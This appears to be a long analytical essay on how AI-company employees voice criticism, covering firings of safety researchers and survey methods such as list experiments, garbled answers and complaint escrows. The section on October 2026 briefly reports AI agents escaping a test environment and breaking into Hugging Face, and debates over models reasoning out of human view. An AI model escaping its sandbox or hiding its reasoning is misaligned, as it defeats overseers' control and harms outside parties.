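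But an outsider cannot easily judge what someone else stands to lose. Researchers who could easily replace their salary might still have had most of their wealth in OpenAI shares, or been unwilling to damage a project they had worked on for years. Sutskever does not fit the description very well either. He had enough conviction to spend a year considering the dismissal, write the memo and vote for it, and he gave way when he thought the company was at stake. Murati may have had conviction too, but in a milder view than Toner's.

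### What 738 signatures can tell us

The letter is good evidence that nearly everyone at OpenAI was willing to publicly demand Altman's return. It is much weaker evidence of what they thought of him, because many of his critics might also have signed.

Suppose that 98 percent of Altman's supporters signed, and the rest were travelling or disliked petitions. If s is the share of employees who supported him and k is the chance that a critic signed, then the share who signed is

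0.98 × s + k × (1 − s).

Setting this equal to 96 percent (more exactly, 738 out of 770) gives the share of supporters for any value of k.

| Chance that a critic signed | Share of staff who supported Altman |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 28% |

If half of Altman's critics refused to sign, he had hardly any critics. But if 95 percent of them signed, most of the company could have had doubts about him. These figures are only illustrative, and the last row assumes that critics behaved almost exactly like supporters. That is an extreme assumption for a whole workforce, although the two best-documented critics, Sutskever and Murati, both backed his return.

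We could learn more from the count if employees had voted by secret ballot instead of signing a letter, and still more if they had voted separately on whether Altman should return and whether the board had been right to distrust him. Sutskever might have voted yes on both. No anonymous staff poll from that week seems to be public, and later surveys could not replace one because some of the people who trusted Altman least have since left.

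## What has happened to AI company staff who spoke up?

Employees who criticise an AI company have usually acted alone or in small groups, unlike the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter demanding their leader's return. Some of these critics have lost their jobs, and the company has generally given a reason other than their criticism.

### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI, left in December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru replied that she would agree only on certain conditions and would otherwise arrange a date to leave. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minority employees in an email to an internal group. Google told her that it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect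 and that the email fell short of what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Gebru had made the two complaints within days of each other, so it is hard to know which, if either, led to her departure.

More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

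OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was not clear at the time what they were accused of leaking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes he was actually fired for warning the board about weak security. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

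Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, as Transformer noted. But Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo apparently did not sign it either, and both left by choice. So OpenAI does not seem to have fired everyone who did not sign.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous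 hotline.

Seven people signed the letter by name and six anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, while a current DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, gave his name. OpenAI's current staff had good reason to be careful, because the company had only just released former employees from the contracts that threatened their vested equity. But four people are too few to show that OpenAI's staff were more afraid than DeepMind's.

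Another disputed dismissal became public in February 2026. OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

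### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct a limited investigation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's main technical contact there. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs.

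Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worried that people would lose the ability to read AI models' reasoning. Many models write it out as they work, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, the two had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs in which models would do more of their reasoning where people couldn't read it. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

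By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

A third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, was campaigning to slow the development of the most advanced AI. None of the three had hidden their views. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so.

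On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the leaker. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

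All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

### What each side says

The researchers say they received no written explanation. They each describe being given a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
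| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Wang adds that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately, as Financial Express reports.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, saying they had worked within the company's norms at the time and in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules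 on how staff may work with outside groups.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its full statement, given in The Indian Express (2026), refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it generally kept employment matters private. A research leader had already told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

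OpenAI has since told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not in itself a problem, which is puzzling because Wang says this access was the only reason she was given. The company may have objected to something she did with an email, but if so, it has not said what.

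OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It also has not said whether it found the source of The Information's report. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the representatives wanted answers by 13 November.

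### Why outsiders cannot easily tell a pretext from a breach

A company that fires someone for a good reason may explain the firing as vaguely as a company using a pretext. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a real breach and a pretext are equally likely. A company with a real case might publish the details 20 percent of the time, because it has to consider lawsuits, its former employees' privacy and its own secrets. A company with a pretext might publish convincing details 5 percent of the time. A vague statement would then follow 80 percent of real breaches and 95 percent of pretexts, so it should raise the outsider's estimate of a pretext only from 50 to 54 percent.

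OpenAI may also have learned to say less about its reasons. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi points out that this explanation made OpenAI look worse.

All three of the people OpenAI fired were prominent internal advocates for safety, which seems suspicious, but even a fair leak inquiry would tend to reach safety researchers first because they have more contact with outside safety groups than most of their colleagues do. If 5 percent of employees were outspoken about safety and OpenAI had picked three at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken would be about 1 in 8,000. But OpenAI was looking for employees who knew about the new model designs and talked to an outside safety researcher. If 80 percent of those employees were outspoken, the chance would be about 51 percent.

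The disappearing messages don't settle the matter either. They make it harder for OpenAI to prove that somebody leaked secrets and for the researchers to prove that they didn't. Korbak says using them is a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He may be right, but a company investigating a leak would also have an honest reason to find them worrying.

A company may also use a real breach to get rid of a critic. If many employees use Signal for work and OpenAI punishes only the critics among them, it is enforcing a real rule selectively. The best available test would be to compare the three with the other employees the investigators questioned. If some of those employees had done the same things, had criticised nobody and still had their jobs, that would be strong evidence of a pretext. If OpenAI had also fired people with no record of criticism for similar conduct, its account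 would be much more believable. An independent reviewer could make this comparison without publishing any secrets.

Another possibility is that OpenAI sincerely but mistakenly believed the researchers had betrayed its trust. Balesni wrote that part of him wished the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. He had earlier called the stated reasons a pretext.

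### Why colleagues may be deterred either way

The dismissals can deter even those remaining OpenAI staff who don't believe the stated reasons were a pretext. In an earlier example, a purely self-interested employee would speak up only if the risk of dismissal were below 1 in 500. Suppose a company that punishes its critics fires 4 percent of them each year. An employee who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that their own company is like this would estimate their risk at 1 in 500.

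Employees who fully accept OpenAI's account have a different problem. They believe three colleagues broke the rules, but they don't know exactly what the rules prohibit. Someone whose job includes talking to auditors may wonder whether a phone call or a Signal message would be a breach, and the easiest way to be safe is to tell the auditors less. Clear rules would help these employees, but they would help those who suspect a pretext much less, since a company looking for an excuse can usually find one in clear rules too.

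The three say this chilling effect has already begun. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute and was relaying what others told him, so this is fairly weak evidence of how common the fear is. In his post on the dismissals, thezvi noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on them. Employees may have been afraid to, but they may also have thought it wrong to discuss colleagues' private affairs, or have believed the company.

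### Critics who kept their jobs

OpenAI staff have also criticised the company publicly without being dismissed. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly in a personal capacity, saying of the company's tactics that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) quotes him as saying he spoke at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He also said that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in debates about regulation.

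Achiam kept his job. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the small team he led and made him its "chief futurist". There is no sign that this was a penalty. But companies can retaliate by giving someone a new role, and outsiders would find that harder to recognise as retaliation than a dismissal.

Many more people spoke up in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Employees of several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways to deliberately slow AI development. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that more than 1,100 had signed by the first afternoon. Wang later counted 1,386 signers, nearly 400 of whom reportedly worked at OpenAI, and guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent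 of employees at the leading AI companies.

Signing the petition probably took little courage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman did not, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down, as The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports. Gameblog's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition as companies. An OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with the chief scientist and asking the government, rather than Altman, to act.

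Wang helped inspire the petition and, according to the three researchers' letter, coined the term "pacing". Even if all three had signed, OpenAI would have dismissed fewer than 1 percent of its employees who signed, so signing alone cannot have been the reason for the dismissals.

Some employees have criticised a leader by name. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backs Leading the Future, a political network that has opposed candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival group, Guardrails Alliance (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). One donor, research engineer Cerón Uribe, told WIRED that "tech billionaires, such as Greg Brockman" had funded the network "to keep AI unregulated".

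OpenAI's position makes this kind of criticism easier. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that OpenAI employees may take part in politics in a personal capacity, and that Brockman's support for the network is also personal. If the company defends its president's donations on these grounds, punishing a research engineer for making one would be hard to justify.

Internal pressure may also have worked. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe a dispute around the time Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of that statement on 1 June.

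Employees who speak up can also keep their jobs but change nothing. The House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, colleagues who heard about this had a reason to think speaking up was futile, even if they thought it was safe.

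### Resigning in order to speak

Someone who resigns and publicly explains why combines exit with voice. The employer can no longer fire them, though it may still have leverage over them through equity, contracts or references. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time. The two DeepMind researchers who revealed that their contracts banned criticism for life had also resigned, in their case over military work.

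Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. He warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The warning spread far beyond the AI industry and reached lawmakers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Hubinger was evidently able to give a warning almost as alarming as Coxon's without leaving, although he did not accuse his employer of irresponsibility.

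The Wall Street Journal reports that after Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. Amodei had already signed the petition in July, and Altman had expressed a similar view then, so the resignation probably did more to get the public's attention than to change either leader's mind.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

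On 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that people outside a company can speak more freely. Another is that giving up a well-paid job makes a warning more believable, although a person who leaves may also have a grudge or a better offer. Leaving also deprives the company of that person's work.

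The case for staying is that insiders can know and do things outsiders can't. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2026 could not have pushed for METR to get more access to the company's records in August, or argued with the chief scientist about the design of the next model. Former employees' knowledge of the company also goes out of date quickly.

Departures may also make the remaining staff quieter. The people most willing to resign in protest probably have low thresholds for speaking. Nobody in Granovetter's crowd would have rioted if the person with a threshold of 0 had gone home beforehand. Former employees can still criticise from outside, but current staff learn little from this about whether it is safe for them to speak.

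OpenAI's recent history provides only limited evidence for this argument. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left the company by May 2024. Of ten researchers and policy staff credited in a December 2023 announcement about OpenAI's safety grants, only three were still at the company. But a company that loses its critics can hire new ones. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI later and became two of its most outspoken employees.

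Their dismissal, whatever the reason, weakens the case for staying. Insiders are useful as critics only if they can speak up and keep their jobs, and anyone deciding whether to stay now has to consider that OpenAI might fire them. But OpenAI agreed with the recommendations of people it had just fired, which suggests that their arguments had some support inside the company.

### Is it safer to criticise a policy than a leader?

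These cases do not show chief executives forgiving criticism of a policy sooner than an accusation of dishonesty, though it seems likely that they would.

| Critic | Target | Audience | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Google's handling of her paper and treatment of staff | Managers and colleagues | Lost her job; Google says she resigned |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's security | Directors | Dismissal, for an alleged leak |
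| Achiam | OpenAI's tactics towards its critics | The public | Kept his job; later a new role |
| Petition signers | The pace of AI development | The US government | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Cerón Uribe | Brockman's political spending | The press | Still at OpenAI when WIRED published |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Model designs, auditors' access and the pace of development | Colleagues, directors and the public | Dismissal, for alleged policy violations |

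Everyone in the table who lost their job had criticised policies or practices. Cerón Uribe, the only person in the table who criticised a leader by name, was still employed when the criticism appeared, but had objected to Brockman's politics, not his honesty or his competence to run OpenAI. The best-documented criticism of Altman's honesty came from Sutskever and Murati, who made it confidentially. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati.

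How OpenAI treats critics may depend more on whether confidential information is involved than on the target of their criticism. The accusations against Aschenbrenner and the three researchers were about how they handled information, whereas Achiam, the petition's signers and Cerón Uribe needed no company secrets to make their points. OpenAI could be tolerating criticism and punishing leaks. Or mishandling information could be the most convenient excuse for punishing critics, one that OpenAI can't use against those who reveal nothing.

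Six cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. Even if five employees had criticised a leader by name and all kept their jobs, the true risk of dismissal could still be high. If each faced a 45 percent risk, all five would keep their jobs about 5 percent of the time. As in the retaliation surveys, the people who speak up may also be those with the least to fear.

To answer this better, researchers would need a company's records of everyone who raised a concern, including those who did so privately. They could then compare outcomes for people who criticised leaders and people who criticised policies, looking at pay, promotions and changes of role as well as dismissals.

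## Can hidden criticism be brought out without exposing the critics?

A board that hears no complaints about its chief executive can't tell whether the staff are content or afraid. An ordinary survey may not help, because people who hide their views from colleagues may hide them from a pollster too. Researchers have developed safer ways of asking, and lawyers and economists have designed ways for critics to come forward together.

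### Counting critics with a list

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without asking any of them to admit it. Suppose a company splits its staff at random into two large groups. The first group sees three statements, such as "I cycle to work", and each person says how many are true of them but not which ones. The second group sees the same three plus "I have confidence in the chief executive". If the first group averages 1.2 and the second 1.8, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 percent of staff have confidence in the chief executive. If 90 percent say they do when asked directly, about 30 percent seem to be hiding their doubts.

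The protection is not perfect, because someone in the second group who answers "none" reveals a lack of confidence. The other statements therefore need to apply to most people.

The political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) to check whether Russians were lying to pollsters about Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. That implies 81 percent support for Putin, compared with 86 percent when pollsters asked directly. A list of past leaders and a second round in March gave similar results. Most of a powerful leader's apparent support can therefore be real, even in a country where opposition is risky. Outsiders may be wrong to assume that employees praise their chief executive only out of fear.

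*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider gap in tests repeated between 2020 and 2022. In February 2021, 63 percent of respondents supported Putin when asked directly, but the list implied only 40 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that nearly a quarter of Russians were pretending, because the researchers found almost the same gap for Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear. His support was 56 percent when respondents were asked directly and 34 percent according to the list.

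A likely reason is that people undercount when they answer from a list, especially when the list is longer. If the average count is 0.1 too low for each item, it will be 0.3 too low for a list of three and 0.4 too low for a list of four. The estimate for the fourth item will then be 10 percentage points too low even if nobody is hiding anything. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they could not be sure. They added that without checks like the Castro test, they might have made strong but mistaken claims about how many people were pretending. A company could run a similar check by asking about a harmless figure, such as a retired founder.

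List experiments also need many respondents. With about 1,600, the Russian estimates had a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. OpenAI had about 770 staff in November 2023, so the margin there would have been about 14 points even if everyone had answered.

People's sincere support for a leader can also depend on how popular they think the leader is. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Noah Buckley and colleagues gave Russians different information about Putin's popularity and found that it changed how many supported him. List experiments indicated that the change was genuine. If employees react the same way, publishing a poll about a chief executive might change their opinions as well as reveal them.

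### Garbled answers

Another method deliberately puts errors into the records. Suppose a survey asks 100 employees whether the chief executive has misled them, and ten answer yes. The system records every "yes" correctly but switches one in five of the 90 "no" answers to "yes". That adds 18, so the file contains 28 "yes" answers.

Anyone who knows the switching rate can work backwards. If r is the share who really answered yes and π is the switching rate, the recorded share is r + π(1 − r), and so

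r = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π) = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 10 percent.

Garbling would add 18 people who had not complained to the 10 who had, so a chief executive who got hold of the file would see 28 names. Each person on the list would have a 36 percent chance of being a critic and could plausibly deny having complained. Without garbling, the file would list only the 10 critics.

Switching answers at random makes the estimate less precise. The system might easily switch 14 or 22 answers by chance instead of 18, and the estimate would then be 5 or 15 percent. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting in advance how many answers the system will switch.

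In an older version, proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, respondents create the errors themselves. For example, they might secretly roll a die, answer "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and tell the truth otherwise. But nervous people often answer "no" whatever the die shows, and once everyone does this, a "yes" is incriminating again. List experiments have a similar weakness inside a company, because a manager can tell staff always to give a low number. When a computer switches the answers, some "no" answers will be recorded as "yes" whatever staff are told to say.

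In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel explain why errors can help. In their model, an employee knows whether a manager is misbehaving, and the manager threatens to punish the employee if someone in charge, such as a board, steps in. If the board investigates only after a complaint, the manager can infer from any investigation that the employee talked. A board that responds too readily to complaints may therefore stop receiving them.

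Suppose the manager threatens to do 10 units of harm to the employee after any investigation. If the board investigates only when the employee complains, the employee avoids all 10 by staying silent. If the board also investigates one time in five when there has been no complaint, the manager would sometimes punish an employee who had kept quiet. A silent employee would then expect to suffer 2 units of harm, so staying silent avoids only 8.

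Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an organisation start with little enforcement and make reports less revealing until people are willing to complain. It can then keep that level of protection and gradually act on more of the reports. Their approach takes into account that some employees may make malicious accusations.

### The test in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers from a university institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer directly or have their answers garbled. Interviewers told the second group that at least one in every five responses would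 be recorded as "yes", so nobody who said yes would be the only one with that answer on record.

| Behaviour by supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of the two more serious kinds of harassment nearly quadrupled. The researchers also tried having interviewers chat with workers to build trust, and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect by itself.

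Garbling is harder to understand than a plain question, so confused workers might have produced some of the increase. When Boudreau and colleagues treated everyone who had failed a comprehension question as having answered "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Workers might also have responded to the script, which told them it was safe to report, rather than to the garbling. Both groups gave similar answers to a later sensitive question that the interviewers asked directly, which is evidence against this explanation, but the researchers could not rule it out. They proposed a trial that used the same script but guaranteed only one "yes" in 100.

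The firm could not have dismissed supervisors on this evidence, because any particular "yes" might be false. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training or a more thorough annual review. The problem was also too widespread for dismissals. In about 40 percent of teams, at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, and in 72 percent at least one reported threats. The researchers told the firm that changing managers' behaviour might be cheaper than firing them all, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

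### Complaints that wait for a match

Surveys can reveal that critics exist, but somebody usually has to make a specific accusation before a board can remove a leader. An information escrow is a third party that holds a complaint and releases it only when a set condition is met. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed using one for sexual harassment, and thought it could also work for whistleblowing. Their system has four steps:

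1. A victim writes an account that names the accused and deposits it with the escrow.
2. The escrow keeps the account confidential and does nothing with it.
3. If someone else deposits a complaint about the same person, the escrow sends both to the authorities together.
4. If nobody does, the complaint stays where it is, though the victim can still report directly at any time.

With an escrow, the first person to come forward does not have to stand alone and does not know whether they are first. Many people with doubts about a leader are unsure whether what happened to them was serious enough to report, and an escrow helps them by showing that someone else objected too. Later depositors have not heard about the first complaint, so they can't have copied it. If two people independently describe the same unusual behaviour, both become easier to believe.

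Escrows can also reduce the number of complaints that anyone hears. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where 10 percent of victims would report harassment directly. They assumed that an escrow would attract 15 percent of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent, but also 5 percent of those who would have reported directly. The chance that a harassing professor would face investigation rose from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. For professors with only one victim it fell slightly, since a lone complaint has no match. Nearly three-quarters of the deposits stayed in escrow permanently, and that share rose to 97 percent when a release needed three complaints instead of two. When 70 percent of victims would have reported directly, the escrow did slightly more harm than good. Ayres and Unkovic based their assumptions on informal guesses by professors and students, so the direction of these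 results is more useful than the exact figures.

An escrow open to a whole team might find more matches than the garment study's survey suggests. When one surveyed worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that another did was only 8 percent, and Boudreau and colleagues concluded that requiring several complaints would miss most cases. But the survey covered only about seven workers per team, and teams had 53 on average. If 7.7 percent of workers had been sexually harassed, as the garbled answers implied, a typical team would have had about four victims, though not necessarily of the same supervisor.

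In 2015, university students began using an escrow built by Callisto, an American nonprofit. Students can save a dated account of an assault and ask for it to go further only if someone else names the same attacker. Callisto later began encrypting the entries so that its own staff could not read them before a match. It also began sending matches to a counsellor, who explains each survivor's options, instead of straight to the university. The confidential holding tank in Cheng and Hsiaw's model of reporting works on the same principle.

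Matching complaints has a further danger. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence, and then punishes severely. Witnesses' reports in this model can become almost worthless as evidence, partly because offenders act so that one witness is less likely to have seen an offence if another has. A board that ignores complaints until it has several could likewise encourage a leader to mistreat one person at a time.

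### Letters that appear only if enough people sign

An organiser can apply the same kind of condition to an open letter by collecting signatures privately and publishing it only if enough people sign. In the earlier example of 100 employees and a shared punishment, anyone who spoke alone lost 27 units, but 20 critics speaking together each gained 1.5. If the letter appears only with at least 20 names, signing can't leave anyone worse off, provided the organiser keeps the names secret until then. Employees can then decide whether to sign without having to guess what their colleagues will do.

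A conditional letter could also have restarted Granovetter's stalled riot, in which one person acted and everyone else was waiting for at least two people to act first. Exactly 50 people in that crowd would act alongside 49 others. A letter to be published only once it had 50 signatures would therefore get all of theirs, and after it was published the others could join one by one.

The organiser has to choose the required number of signatures carefully, because a low number won't reassure timid people and a high one may never be reached. Some people may also refuse to sign because they expect the letter to succeed without them. The Right to Warn letter of 2024 instead protected its more cautious signers by leaving out six of the 13 names, but readers then had to trust that the employers listed for those six were correct.

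A conditional letter suits a shared opinion, such as a loss of confidence in the chief executive. An escrow is better for people who have had separate experiences with the same leader and may not know about each other.

### What hotlines achieve

Many large companies already have a hotline or web form for reporting misconduct, often because the law requires a reporting channel. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the records of a large hotline provider and found that companies whose employees made more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines. The hotlines did not necessarily cause the difference, because well-run companies may be better both at encouraging reports and at staying out of trouble. Still, a board should not take few hotline reports as a sign that all is well.

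A hotline might be quiet because it doesn't work. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that about a fifth had obstacles that could hinder reporting. A board can easily test for this by having someone place a call.

Even a working hotline may pick up only a small part of the problem. In the garment factories, 68 percent of the workers who disclosed sexual harassment under direct questioning said they had also reported it internally. If so, management would have known of harassment affecting about 1.9 percent of workers, roughly a quarter of the rate estimated from the garbled answers.

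A hotline lets the first critic stay anonymous, but their complaint may be the only one, and investigators may decide that a single unsigned accusation is not enough to act on.

### Five people who see the chief executive every day

All these tools work best in large groups, but usually only a few people know a chief executive's conduct well. Suppose five executives work closely with the chief executive, and two of them believe the chief executive is deceiving the board but haven't told each other.

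A list experiment is useless with only five executives, because one person's answer would change a group's average too much. Garbling is not much better. If two executives answered "yes" and the system switched each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20 percent, the board would always see at least two "yes" answers. But it would also see at least two in 26 percent of cases if all five executives were happy with the chief executive. Two "yes" answers might therefore justify a closer look at the chief executive, but not a dismissal.

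The board could instead adapt Chassang and Padró i Miquel's idea and interview all five executives privately every year, even if no one has complained. The chief executive would then not be able to tell from an interview whether anyone had complained.

The details executives give in those interviews could still identify them. If only three people were in the meeting where the chief executive gave a false account, a complaint about that meeting has three possible authors. Removing those details would protect the author but leave an investigator with little to check. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023 because most of the screenshots supporting their case had come from Mira Murati.

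An escrow holds complaints until at least two have been filed, so two critics on a team of five executives could each give full details without having to go first. But if each independently has a 30 percent chance of using it, the chance that both do is only 9 percent. If all five executives were critics, the chance of at least two complaints would be 47 percent. After a match, the chief executive may still work out who complained, so the escrow does more to ensure that no critic complains alone than to keep critics anonymous.

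A system that holds each complaint until a second person files a matching one could also expose critics to a trap. An executive loyal to the chief executive could file a false complaint to find out whether a real one was waiting, and the false complaint would release the real one. Ayres and Unkovic recognise this danger. One defence would be to send matched complaints to an outside investigator, who would question each accuser separately before telling anyone at the company.

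The chief executive also risks being falsely accused, especially if one of the five wants the job. Suppose each of two executives has a 5 percent chance of falsely accusing an innocent leader. If they decide independently, the chance that both accuse the leader is 1 in 400, so two matching complaints would be strong evidence. If they plan it together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20. People who work together every day can easily agree on a story, or talk each other into an unfair view without meaning to. Ayres and Unkovic also worry that an accused person may have to respond from memory to an account the accuser wrote years earlier. They suggest letting people who expect an accusation deposit their own version of events.

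Much depends on who runs the system. In Bangladesh, one interviewer did not follow the procedure for recording garbled answers, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's interviews. The personnel department usually reports to the chief executive, so it would be a poor choice to handle complaints about that person. An outside firm hired by management has a reason to keep management happy. The independent directors could choose and pay the operator, but an executive who thinks those directors are too close to the chief executive may not trust their choice either. Encryption like Callisto's reduces how much people need to trust the operator before a match, but not afterwards.

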